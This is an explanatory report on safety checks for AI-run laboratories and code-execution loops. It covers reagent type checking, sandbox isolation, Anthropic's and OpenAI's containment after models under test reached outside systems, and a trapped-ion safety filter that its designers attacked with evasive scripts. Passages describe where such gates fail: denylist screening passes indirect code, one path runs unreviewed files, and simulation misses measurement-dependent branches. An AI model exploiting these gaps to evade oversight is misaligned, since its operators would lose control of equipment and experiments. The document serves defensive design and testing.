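In ordinary programming, a type is a category of data, such as number or text, and a compiler can refuse a program that adds a number to a word. BioScript also has types for liquids, which are the 68 reactivity groups. Many liquids belong to several groups, so a liquid's type is a set of groups. The materials in the team's test programs belonged to about three groups on average.

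Ott and colleagues first computed the result of mixing liquids from different groups. They marked a pair of groups as hazardous if any chemical in one was rated Incompatible with any chemical in the other. Otherwise, they used commercial chemistry software to find which groups the products belong to, and added the two original groups because some of each ingredient usually remains unreacted. The calculation took 31 minutes, and the compiler can reuse the finished table for every program.

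Suppose one liquid belongs to groups A and B, and another belongs to C, D and E. Before allowing them to be mixed, the compiler looks up all six pairs of groups, one from each liquid. If any pair is hazardous, it rejects the mixture. Otherwise, the mixture's type contains all five groups, plus those of any possible products. A third liquid has to be compatible with all of these groups. The compiler never removes a group, even if a reaction has used up the ingredient it came from, so long protocols accumulate groups and false rejections become more likely.

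The programmer doesn't have to write any of these types. The compiler turns each instruction into a condition, such as "the result's type must include everything this mixing step can produce", and passes them all to a solver. If no assignment of types satisfies every condition, the compiler rejects the program as a potential hazard before any droplet moves. In the tests, the solver took 1.6 seconds on average.

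The compiler can do this even for programs with loops and conditions, which simpler checks can't handle. It gives each variable a single type broad enough for every branch and every pass through a loop, so it doesn't need to predict which branch will run. It may reject a program because of a branch that would never have run, but if it accepts a program, the result holds for every path.

The compiler also tracks which liquids still exist. Once a program has mixed a droplet into something else, the original droplet's name no longer refers to anything, and a later instruction that uses it is an error. The compiler does not track how much of each liquid there is.

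### What the tests and the proof establish

Ott and colleagues tested the compiler on descriptions of five documented accidents. In one, someone mixed two common swimming-pool cleaners and produced a toxic gas. In another, a student added acetone to a mixture of two other chemicals and it exploded. The compiler rejected all five descriptions and accepted all 14 procedures that the team knew to be safe, including a glucose test and a standard method for copying DNA.

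All nineteen verdicts were correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, catching all five accidents would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 45%, even if the accidents were a random sample. The false rejection rate for safe procedures could be as high as 19%. The accidents were also not a random sample. People had already investigated and published them, so a public table is most likely to cover hazards like these.

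One of the paper's examples looks like a false rejection, though Ott and colleagues present it as a success. The compiler rejects a published way of making the painkiller acetaminophen because one step mixes water with acetonitrile, a common solvent, which they write produces a highly poisonous gas. However, chemists routinely mix these two liquids for liquid chromatography, a method of separating the components of a sample. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, half the volume of each reaction was a solution in acetonitrile, and the rest was oxidant and water. A laboratory that enforced BioScript's rule against this mixture would have to give up a lot of ordinary chemistry.

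*BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the language, explains that a programmer can override a refusal after seeing the errors and warnings. This makes sense when the programmer is a chemist who needs a hazardous reaction. In a self-driving laboratory, only a person should be able to override the check, because it can't reliably block an experiment if the software that proposed the experiment can override the refusal.

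False acceptances are a bigger concern. The types don't include temperature, pH, volume or concentration. The compiler approves another published route to acetaminophen, which heats a mixture at 105 °C for 24 hours, and would also approve it at 205 °C. Pairs rated Caution also pass, because the rule for building the table makes an entry hazardous only for Incompatible pairs.

Without a check on volume, the paper's DNA-copying program has the same weakness as the acid program with the dead pH probe. It measures an evaporating droplet on each of 50 passes and adds 50 microlitres whenever the droplet is too small. If the sensor always read low, the program would add 2.5 millilitres to a chip designed for droplets. The compiler accepts the program because every droplet has a permitted type.

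Ott and colleagues suggest extending the types with ranges such as low, medium and high concentration. With three ranges for each liquid, every pair of groups would need nine entries instead of one. They point out that the available chemical datasets don't report these properties, so somebody would first have to collect the data.

They also prove that a program the compiler accepts can never perform an unsafe operation. In their mathematical model, a program that reaches an unsafe mixing step gets stuck, because the model has no rule for continuing. They show that an accepted program can always take its next step and that the rest of the program is still acceptable afterward, so by induction it never gets stuck.

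The proof assumes that the table covers every dangerous reaction. Amin (2021), in a commentary on the language, describes the type system as "based on a table of real hazards". If the table lacks a reaction, or if somebody fills a reservoir with the wrong liquid, a dangerous reaction can occur even though the proof is valid. Amin contrasts BioScript with Puddle, a later platform that relies on feedback during the run instead of checks beforehand. Feedback can reveal a mislabelled liquid, but only after the robot has started using it.

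### Newer checks, and models that judge for themselves

Recent designs apply the same idea to whole laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that draws on *Safe-SDL*. Before execution, VERID's simulation gate checks compatibility tables together with container volumes and rejects combinations that could react dangerously. Checking both at once addresses one of BioScript's main gaps.

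An AI agent could also assess the chemistry. In June 2026, Yeonghun Kang, Shi Xuan Leong and colleagues released a preprint on El Agente Seguro, an agent for chemical safety. Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that project, suggest connecting it to their own system to assess hazards before a person approves a campaign's limits, but they have not tested this. Their system needs such an assessment because, as they acknowledge, none of its checks covers whether an experiment is hazardous. The checks blocked or deferred 12 of its agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a busy instrument or a full queue.

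As proposed, such an agent would assess each campaign once, before approval, when no individual experiment exists yet. It would therefore have to judge every combination the limits allow, which is much harder than judging a single recipe. This is manageable for a plate of 28 known wells, but for 40 reagents in any combination, the laboratory would also need a check on each proposed experiment.

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety, using 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. In the scenarios, models had to identify hidden dangers and respond to complex, high-stakes situations. Every model made mistakes, and these included ranking risks in the wrong order and inventing facts. Further training on safety material helped the smaller models substantially, but other advanced techniques helped surprisingly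 little.

Those results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But even a model that judged 99% of mixtures correctly would misjudge about 360 in a campaign of 36,000 reactions, like the one Ginkgo ran with GPT-5. The kind of test matters too. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for robots in laboratories, warns of "paper safety", where an agent recites the rules correctly but fails to apply them in a cluttered physical laboratory. It also criticizes earlier robot benchmarks for overlooking incompatible reagents and treating safety as little more than avoiding collisions.

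A sensible compromise is to let a model veto experiments that the table permits, but not override the table's refusals. The model might then catch a three-way reaction that no pairwise table contains, and its mistakes would block experiments rather than cause accidents. Monitoring during the run can add some protection. *Chemist Eye* (2026), which uses a model that interprets images to monitor self-driving laboratories, reached 88% at spotting possible hazards in data from a laboratory with three mobile robots. However, a camera cannot distinguish between two clear liquids in a flask, so monitoring cannot replace checking the reagents beforehand.

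### Vinegar and baking soda in the leaf-dye laboratory

Suppose the leaf-dye researchers now want to know how acidity changes the dye's colour. They add diluted white vinegar and a baking soda solution to the list of permitted reagents, both at 0.5 moles per litre. Vinegar is an acid and baking soda is a carbonate. Suppose the table rates this pair as Caution because mixing them gives off gas, and rates all other pairs as compatible.

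Refusing every Caution pair would end the study, so the designer allows these pairs under two conditions. The vessel must be open, and the reagents added to it must not be able to produce more than 50 mL of gas in total. Mixing one millilitre of each solution can produce about 12 mL of carbon dioxide at room temperature. The reagent in shorter supply limits the reaction, so the software calculates the maximum gas volume by multiplying the smaller of the two total volumes by 12.25.

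The system proposes four additions, with colour measurements in between.

| Proposed step | Liquid in the vessel afterwards | Most gas possible in total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 mL of leaf extract, in two portions | 20 mL | None | Accept |
| Add 3 mL of vinegar | 23 mL | None | Accept |
| Add 5 mL of baking soda solution | 28 mL | 37 mL | Accept, if the vessel is open |
| Add 2 mL of vinegar | 30 mL | 61 mL | Refuse |

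Each addition is between 0.5 and 10 mL, and the vessel never holds more than 60 mL, so the original bounds would have allowed every step. The new check rejects the last step because the vessel would then have received 5 mL of each reagent. No pump has started yet, so the system can reduce the last addition to 1 mL. This lowers the volume of gas that could form to 49 mL, and the revised protocol passes the gate.

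The software next reserves 4 mL of vinegar and 5 mL of baking soda solution in the inventory. Without this reservation, it could assign 4 mL of vinegar to each of two experiments when only 6 mL is in stock. After the run, the software replaces the reserved amounts with the amounts the pumps delivered. Liu and colleagues' system keeps a similar ledger for measurements, and it refused three requests to queue wells that were already in the queue. Accepting them would have used the budget twice for the same wells.

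The same campaign also shows that a cap needs a proper procedure for changing it. A researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record without the usual approval. The increase was reasonable, but someone could have entered a wrong number just as easily.

The leaf-dye experiment now drains into an empty waste bottle, which has the same 50 mL limit on gas. The next experiment uses 5 mL of vinegar and no baking soda, so nothing can react in its vessel. But draining it would add to what the leaf-dye experiment left in the bottle, bringing the totals to 9 mL of vinegar and 5 mL of baking soda solution, enough to produce 61 mL of gas. The gate therefore refuses the experiment.

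This refusal is too strict, because most of the baking soda has already reacted and released its gas in the first vessel. The amount left is what about 1 mL of the solution would contain, so the new vinegar could produce only 12 mL of gas. The designer could have the software subtract the amount that should have reacted, but the inventory would then be wrong whenever a reaction stopped early. BioScript keeps the original groups in a mixture's type for much the same reason. The designer could avoid the problem without changing the calculation by adding a second waste bottle for experiments that use no baking soda.

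Finally, the campaign needs a cap on the total amount of each reagent. If 200 vessels each receive 4 mL of vinegar, the laboratory will use 800 mL, even though no vessel exceeds its limit. The inventory software can stop the campaign when the total reaches 100 mL. It's safer still to put only 100 mL within the robot's reach, because that limit holds even if the software fails.

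## Limiting what a code-execution loop can reach

The surest way to limit how much vinegar the robot could use was to put only 100 mL within its reach. A similar approach suits code-execution loops, because a list of permitted instructions works badly when the experiment is a program. A general-purpose language offers many ways to write the same operation. A program can destroy a file's contents by deleting the file, overwriting it with nothing, or calling a library function with an unrelated name, so a reviewer who searches the code for "delete" will find only some of these operations.

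On an ordinary computer, a program can't access the disk directly. It has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the program's permissions, so a program without permission to change a file can't change it, however its code is written. Reviewing the code is still an easy way to catch mistakes before they waste a run, but the firm limits have to be on what the program can reach.

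These limits can also block experiments the loop is meant to run. In *Sandboxing and AI*, security engineer akingscote (2026) describes a "delicate balance" between restricting an agent's permissions and letting it perform many privileged actions. Whoever sets the limits therefore needs to know which experiments each one rules out.

### Files and network

A code-execution loop usually gets its input data as read-only files, one scratch folder for its output, and access to nothing else. It can count the duplicate rows in a customer table, for example, but can't delete them. This protects both the data and the script that scores the results, which a loop working to raise its score should never be able to edit. The drawback is that the loop can't correct errors in the source data or compare its results with a colleague's unless somebody copies the files in.

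Closing the network stops the program from sending data out, changing other people's systems, downloading unexamined code, or looking up the answer to its assigned problem. It also rules out any experiment that needs new data, an online service or a live website. An allowlist of destinations is less restrictive. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend a strict network allowlist, with a monitored gateway for whatever access the work requires. Each entry needs thought, because a site allowed as a source of data can also receive the laboratory's data if it lets anyone upload files.

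### Packages and credentials

Most research code depends on packages of software that other people have published. Installing a package can run its publisher's code with all of the loop's permissions. Language models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish harmful code under one of those names. A frozen mirror, which is a local copy of a package collection from a fixed date, prevents both problems if somebody has vetted its contents. It also prevents software updates during a campaign, whose effects could be mistaken for experimental results. But the loop can't get new tools or security fixes until somebody refreshes the mirror.

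A program that can read a credential, such as a password or key, can do anything that credential allows, even if the experiment doesn't require it. If a researcher's cloud key is in a configuration file, a loop that only needs to read one table may also be able to rent a hundred machines. It is safest to keep keys where the program can't read them. Experiments that need a private database or a paid service, such as a commercial model, can still run if a separate program holds the key and attaches it to approved requests. The key can also be read-only and expire when the campaign ends.

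### Budgets and further processes

Reading a script can't always show whether it will stop, but a timer can stop it anyway. Budgets for time, memory, disk space and money prevent a faulty script from filling a disk or running up a large bill. The time budget also limits how long a system has to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

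Limiting each run isn't enough, because a ten-minute limit per script still allows a thousand scripts. Acharya and colleagues set caps on attempts per step, total repairs and total cost before execution starts. Budgets block long training runs and simulations of rare events, and they can also bias the results. A short budget favours a method that improves quickly and then levels off over one that starts slowly but ends up better.

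A program can also start other programs, which may keep running after it has finished or multiply until the machine stops responding. Forbidding this would break much ordinary software, since training programs commonly start several helper processes to load data. It is better to put all the processes from one run in a group, cap their number, count their combined resource use against one budget, and stop them together. The loop should also have no way to schedule jobs for later or on other machines. These limits rule out experiments that need many machines, and a low process cap slows down those that would test several settings in parallel.

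### Degrees of isolation

The options for enforcing these limits differ mainly in how much the program still shares with the host, the computer it runs on. A flaw in a shared part can expose everything else on the host. The speeds below are rough because they depend heavily on the workload.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Cost in speed | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | The kernel, the installed software and anything the permissions leave open | Almost none | Little to set up, but somebody has to check permissions on a machine full of other things |
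| Container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes | The kernel | Usually slight; starts in about a second | Somebody has to build an image of the required software and connect the data |
| Virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Often a few per cent, more for heavy disk use; starts in anything from under a second to a minute | It reserves memory, and sharing a graphics processor takes extra work |
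| Separate machine with no network | Nothing, apart from what people carry in and out | None while it runs | People have to bring data, packages and results by hand |

Start-up time can dominate a loop of short scripts, though it hardly matters for a program that trains for hours. A thousand two-second scripts take about 33 minutes. If each gets a fresh virtual machine that needs 30 seconds to start, they take almost nine hours. One solution is to start a single virtual machine for the campaign and a fresh container inside it for each script. The scripts then can't leave files behind for one another, and a flaw in the container exposes only that virtual machine.

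Physical disconnection is much more awkward for a large organization. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

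Strong isolation from the host doesn't make up for weakness elsewhere. A virtual machine with an open network and an administrator's key inside protects little besides the host. A draft scheme from March 2026 therefore scores seven layers of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) separately, including its files, network and credentials. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column by the chief executive of Coder, which sells software in this market, explains how the scheme rates the strength of each layer from 0, where nothing enforces the limit, to 4, where the limit is structural. At 1, the program has to cooperate, and at 3, the kernel enforces a restriction that nobody can undo. A sentence in the prompt forbidding internet access would score 1 at most.

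### A small model, a fixed dataset and eight hours

Suppose a company wants a loop to tune a small model that sorts customer messages into 12 categories. It has 50,000 labelled messages and one graphics processor, and each training run takes 12 minutes. The person responsible sets these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Files | Training and validation messages are read-only; scratch space is 50 GB; the final test messages are stored elsewhere |
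| Network | No outbound connections |
| Packages | A mirror frozen on the day before the campaign |
| Credentials | None |
| Budget | 30 minutes per run and eight hours in total, on a clock outside the virtual machine |
| Processes | At most 16, all of which stop when the run ends |

The language model that writes the scripts runs outside the virtual machine. A small program passes each script in and brings the log and scores back, so the scripts don't need a connection of their own. The read-only setting prevents changes to the dataset, and a content hash, a short code calculated from the data, would reveal any that occurred. Acharya and colleagues identify their inputs with content hashes, though they describe their system as a research harness, not an operating-system sandbox.

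If the company reserves the last half hour for a final test, the loop has time for 37 training runs. Testing more settings leaves fewer runs for each, so differences must be larger to stand out from chance variation. Suppose accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With two settings and 18 runs each, the loop can reliably detect a difference of about 0.33 points (two standard errors). With nine settings and four runs each, the difference between any two has to be about 0.71 points.

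| Research question | Can the loop answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which learning rate gives the best accuracy? | Yes |
| Would half the training messages do almost as well? | Yes, by training on a subset |
| Are wrong labels holding the model back? | Yes, by correcting a copy in the scratch space |
| Would a method published last week do better? | Only if the loop can write it with the packages it has |
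| Does the model cope with this week's messages? | No, because the dataset is fixed |
| Is a commercial model more accurate? | No, because that needs a network connection and a key |
| Would accuracy keep rising over three days of training? | No, because the budget is eight hours |
| Do customers get faster replies? | No, because that needs a trial with real customers |

Some of these refusals are easy to reverse. For example, a person can add a copy of this week's messages, with anything private removed, to the next campaign, and the loop still needs no network access. Refusing a trial with customers is harder to reverse, because the trial affects people outside the experiment and no virtual machine setting can contain those effects.

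The fixed dataset also determines which harms anyone will notice. If it contains few messages in Spanish, the loop may raise overall accuracy while making the model worse at Spanish. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in an experiment where its model Claude looked for ways to reduce alignment failures (unwanted behaviour in AI models). The researchers rejected a method only if it damaged a limited set of capabilities chosen in advance, so the accepted methods may have damaged others. Before the campaign starts, the company running the loop should decide what must not get worse and include enough examples in the dataset to measure it.

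### What Anthropic and OpenAI adopted

Developers of the largest models face the same choices with far more capable systems. After models under test reached outside systems in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described how they would contain such tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new default for cybersecurity evaluations is a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox can connect only to the API of the model being tested, and the API keys stay outside it. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic asks the same of outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It has also set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

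Evaluators should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second statement may be false, and Anthropic thinks a false statement like this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it encountered were real. A classifier also checks for attempts to leave the environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

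OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to reach for AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the containment guidelines include testing every service a model could touch, keeping records of agents' activity in storage that allows no later edits, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

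OpenAI at first kept some connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company tightened its network restrictions after its own testing found weaknesses in almost all of these services. The warning applies to smaller laboratories too, since networks described as closed often have exceptions for routine services. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was combining sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines, and network barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also says it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

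OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages so that agents could still do web research. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still have browsers and coding tools, and that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Saved pages are enough for learning to search, but they can't show how a real website responds to something new. Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

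All of this comes from the companies' own accounts, which are better evidence of what they decided to do than of how well it works. The measures delayed the companies' work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", with many workloads still paused until they met the new requirements. It estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it covers, but gives no figure for isolation. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

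## Requiring a simulated run before the real one

A sandbox can keep a program away from other computers, but a program that runs a laboratory needs access to the pumps and heaters. Simulation-first gating checks what the program would do with them by first running it in a software model of the laboratory, which records every operation. A checker then compares the record with preset bounds, and the program may run on the real equipment only if the whole record stays within them.

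Suppose the leaf-dye laboratory lets a language model write its protocols as programs. One program adds 10 mL of water twice, switches on the stirrer, and then runs a loop six times, each time adding 8 mL of water and heating at 60 °C for five minutes. Each line is within its limits, but the simulated record shows the vessel reaching 60 mL on the fifth pass and 68 mL on the sixth, so the checker rejects the program. The simulation takes a fraction of a second because it moves its clock forward instead of waiting for the water to heat.

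Simulation also helps with general-purpose languages, which offer many ways to write the same operation. The simulated pump receives the same six requests for 8 mL however strange the code looks.

### Machines are easier to simulate than chemistry

The leaf-dye simulation only has to add up volumes and minutes. Predicting how much dye the leaves release, or whether a mixture foams, would require a model of the chemistry, which is far less reliable than a model of a machine. A machine model uses measurements that people can make once, such as the size of a vessel or the reach of a robot arm. A reaction also depends on impurities, surfaces and mixing, which nobody may have measured for a new mixture, and people often run experiments to study new mixtures.

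Models of the machine differ in what they cover. Some only confirm that the robot's software accepts each command. Others track volumes and pipette tips, and the most detailed ones calculate whether a moving arm will hit something. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that standard software simulators caught code errors in earlier projects, but physical failures persisted. Their own system, at Argonne National Laboratory, requires a program to pass a physics simulation before the real run. In their example, "seal the plate" can require a robot to fetch a plate, carry it to the sealer and start the sealing. Some machines also have to open before they can take a plate. If a program omits that step, all its commands may still be valid, but the arm would push the plate against a closed door.

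Some systems have a language model check the protocol instead of simulating it. R&D World describes AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which gives each protocol back to the model with a checklist and can repeat this until the model reports no remaining errors. Instructions for four of the five test experiments always loaded onto the robot, but the robot fully executed only two. An expert engineer working with the system improved the results considerably but still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands. Comparing a simulated record with upper limits wouldn't catch a missing command either, but the leaf-dye limits would catch a missing stirring command because they allow heating only with the stirrer on.

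### The trapped-ion safety filter

The most closely examined gate of this kind guards experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers cool and control them. Researchers use them to build quantum computers. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Duke University in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the control programs. A bad program could damage the apparatus, so the model can reach the equipment only through a separate program, the safety filter. Wang and colleagues assume that the model isn't malicious but may reason badly or follow misleading text in a log or error message.

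Every call from the model needs a token, a digital permit that covers only the exact call the filter reviewed. If the model changes even one voltage afterwards, the token is not valid for the changed call. Tokens from the automatic review work only once. Without these limits, the model could get a harmless program approved, fix what looks like a small bug, and run something nobody had checked.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly ties approval to a file's contents, in this case for a pipetting robot. The system ran a 236-command protocol in a simulator that matched the robot's software version, then recorded the protocol file's content hash. The gateway to the robot would reject any file with a different hash.

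In its automatic review, the trapped-ion filter first screens the script for known ways of reaching the host computer. If the script passes, the filter simulates it and compares every frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits set for each device. An operator can therefore set a tighter limit for one delicate instrument than for others of the same type.

*Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (2022) describes the simulator, which is older than the filter. Riesebos and Brown built it so that programmers could test control software without the hardware. It replaces each device driver, the software that operates a device, with a simulated one. When a program calls the simulated driver, the simulator adds a timestamped entry to that device's record. A test can then look up what any output would have been at any moment.

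In tests on 14 common experiments, the simulator ran 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average, mainly because it skips the waiting. One experiment with many short operations ran slightly slower in simulation than on the hardware. The simulated length of an experiment was off by 2.1% on average when Riesebos and Brown chose the better of two timing settings for each type of experiment. The simulator can't reliably predict when a program will issue a command too late for the hardware to carry it out, so an approved program may still stop with an error partway through.

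The filter's response depends on the action and on what the simulator covers:

| Proposed action | Response |
|---|---|
| A script that keeps every device within its limits | The filter issues a token. |
| A script that takes any device over a limit | The filter blocks it. |
| A script that uses a device or function with no configured limits | The filter blocks it and refers it to the operator. |
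| Any script while the simulator is unavailable | The filter blocks it and refers it to the operator. |
| A sensitive action, especially one that risks irreversible damage | Only the operator can issue a token. |
| A call to an instrument the simulator doesn't cover | Only the operator can issue a token. |
| Opening the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber | The filter always refuses. |
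| Heating the oven that supplies atoms to the trap | The model has no connection to the oven. |

By default, therefore, nothing unfamiliar can run until the operator acts. An operator's token can cover repeated use up to a quota, so one human decision may authorize many calls. The operator can revoke the token at any time.

The safeguards in the last two rows protect the equipment in different ways. The oxygen valve is protected only if the filter works and is configured correctly. The oven runs from a separate power supply that the model can't reach, so a bug in the filter can't switch it on. The drawback is that a person has to load new atoms because the model can't.

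The filter saves time by storing the hash of each approved script and skipping the simulation if the model submits the same script again. But if the operator lowers a limit, scripts approved earlier can still run under the old limit until the operator deletes their stored approvals. Wang and colleagues rely on the operator to do this, because simulating every stored script again after each change would take too long. Storing the version of the limits with each hash would probably be safer. Changing a limit would then cancel old approvals automatically, and the filter would simulate a script again only when the model next submitted it.

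With the filter in place, the model built a complete set of calibrations, from cooling the ions to measuring how long they keep a quantum state. When the operator asked for faster cooling, the model switched to a different cooling scheme and cut the time from about 80 milliseconds to 19. A system limited to approved methods could have adjusted the original scheme but not replaced it. The filter therefore allowed useful new programs, although the operator still had to supply hardware details and some advice.

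### What 1,932 scripts revealed

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter on a second trapped-ion system, at the University of Maryland. They used 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and some by hand, each with a predicted outcome. About 250 further tests targeted the filter's internal interfaces. To the team's knowledge, this was the first systematic attack on a safety filter for physical laboratory equipment.

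The filter blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including when the excess built up over a loop, like the water in the leaf-dye example, or came from a prerecorded sequence. It also approved all 631 scripts in a control set of realistic calibrations.

Wang and colleagues credit the lack of false rejections to the filter's design, which bases every verdict on fixed limits and a simulated record, without a language model. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but a filter with its limits set too low would reject good scripts just as predictably. The result depends on how well the limits suited the control scripts, and the same team was responsible for both.

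QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory involved, says that "every unsafe or disallowed request is correctly blocked". The filter did approve some scripts written to evade it, which readers could easily miss from this wording. The main result is limited to "intended" actions, meaning those that a script requests through the devices' ordinary functions.

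Some of the approvals follow from choices about who is responsible for what. For example, the filter doesn't limit the combined power of several laser beams unless the operator writes such a limit. Three gaps remain that Wang and colleagues regard as open:

- The initial screening of the code can't recognize every way of writing a forbidden operation.
- The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of every device, so its record can differ from what the hardware would do.
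- One software path can run a file from the model before the filter has reviewed it.

The third gap should be the easiest to close, because it lies outside the gate and closing it doesn't require better simulation. Wang and colleagues left it open to keep the model working efficiently and plan to close it later.

The paper is also inconsistent about undeclared devices. In the design description, the filter blocks any script that uses a device without configured limits, but the results list channels outside the configuration among those that pass. Anyone adopting the design should test this by submitting a harmless script for an undeclared device.

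### Moving the code check to an allowlist

The simulation stage is already designed to reject unknown devices, but the screening before it uses a denylist, and the attack exploited this weakness. Wang and colleagues want to replace the denylist with an allowlist of constructs that the rest of the filter can simulate and check.

Their test gives some reason to think this would work. All the control scripts called devices directly by name and used only the standard control and numerical libraries. Every evasive script that got through used some less direct form, so an allowlist based on the control scripts would have separated the two groups completely.

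The allowlist would need maintenance and cause more false rejections. If a researcher's script used a new library to shape laser pulses, the denylist would pass it to the simulator, while the allowlist would reject it until somebody had reviewed the library and added it. Wang and colleagues accept this because the filter would then mostly err by rejecting unfamiliar code rather than by approving unsafe code. But the result of no false rejections applies only to the current filter. The allowlist would need its own test, with scripts that weren't used to write it.

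### Twenty measurements, a million paths

Simulation works less well for programs that use a measurement to decide what to do next. A simulated instrument has nothing to measure, so somebody has to choose its readings in advance. In the trapped-ion filter, the simulated light detector always counts zero photons, as if the ion were dark. If a program fires a laser only when the ion is bright, the simulated run never records that pulse.

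Suppose a leaf-dye program measures the colour 20 times and adds 5 mL of water each time the colour is too dark. If the simulated colour is always pale, the record contains no additions and the program passes. In the real run, dark leaves could make it add 100 mL to a vessel with a 60 mL limit.

Each measurement doubles the number of possible paths through the program. Twenty measurements give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, and the simulation follows only one of them. Simulating them all would take about 12 days at one second per path. Loops can be worse, since the earlier acid program has no fixed number of paths because it keeps measuring until the pH is low enough.

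The trapped-ion filter therefore doesn't automatically approve programs when its code screening detects operations that depend on a measurement. This excludes some useful experiments from automatic approval, such as resetting an ion according to its measured state, which must happen too quickly for a language model to take part. The paper's calibrations didn't need such responses because their programs fixed every operation in advance.

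Slower experiments can avoid the restriction by ending the program at each measurement. The language model reads the result and submits another short program, which gets its own simulated run. In the leaf-dye laboratory, this might add a few seconds each time. Each simulation has to start from the laboratory's current state, because 20 short programs that each add 5 mL would all pass if every simulation started with an empty vessel.

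VERID, the laboratory system with a gate for reagent compatibility, requires a simulated run before the real one. As *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* explains, VERID copies its current record of the equipment and liquids before each simulated run. It then checks the program again just before sending it to the hardware, in case something has changed.

For some limits, the checker can calculate the worst case without following any paths. Twenty additions of at most 5 mL can't exceed 100 mL, regardless of the measurements. BioScript's compiler handles branches in a similar way, which again leads to some false rejections. Wang and colleagues leave the safe handling of branches to future work.

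### How much a clean test proves

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a gate falsely rejects a fraction p of acceptable scripts, the chance that it approves n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 631 scripts, p is about 0.47%. If the true false-rejection rate were higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one false rejection more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by n, the number of scripts, gives a quick approximation of p.

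| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 631 | 0.47% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

The first two rows show the BioScript tests. The trapped-ion test is much stronger, but a false rejection rate of 0.47% would still mean about 170 rejections in a campaign of 36,000 acceptable experiments.

Measuring false acceptances requires a separate test using proposals that the gate should refuse, because approving thousands of good scripts provides no evidence about how the gate treats bad ones. To claim a false-acceptance rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to test about 2,995 bad proposals and have the gate refuse them all. If the gate approved one, the laboratory would need to test about 4,740 in total to make the same claim.

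The 1,932 scripts can't support that claim. They appear to include the 631 acceptable ones, which leaves about 1,300, and some of those couldn't run in the simulator. The attackers also chose their scripts to find weaknesses, which is a good way to discover gaps, but it means the share that got through isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary script would.

These calculations assume that the test proposals are independent and resemble the ones the gate will receive later. Suppose a laboratory produced 631 test scripts by changing the numbers in 12 templates. If scripts from the same template always passed or failed together, the test would amount to 12 trials, and the upper bound would be 22% instead of 0.47%. Running the same script repeatedly also adds no information, because a deterministic gate returns the same result every time.

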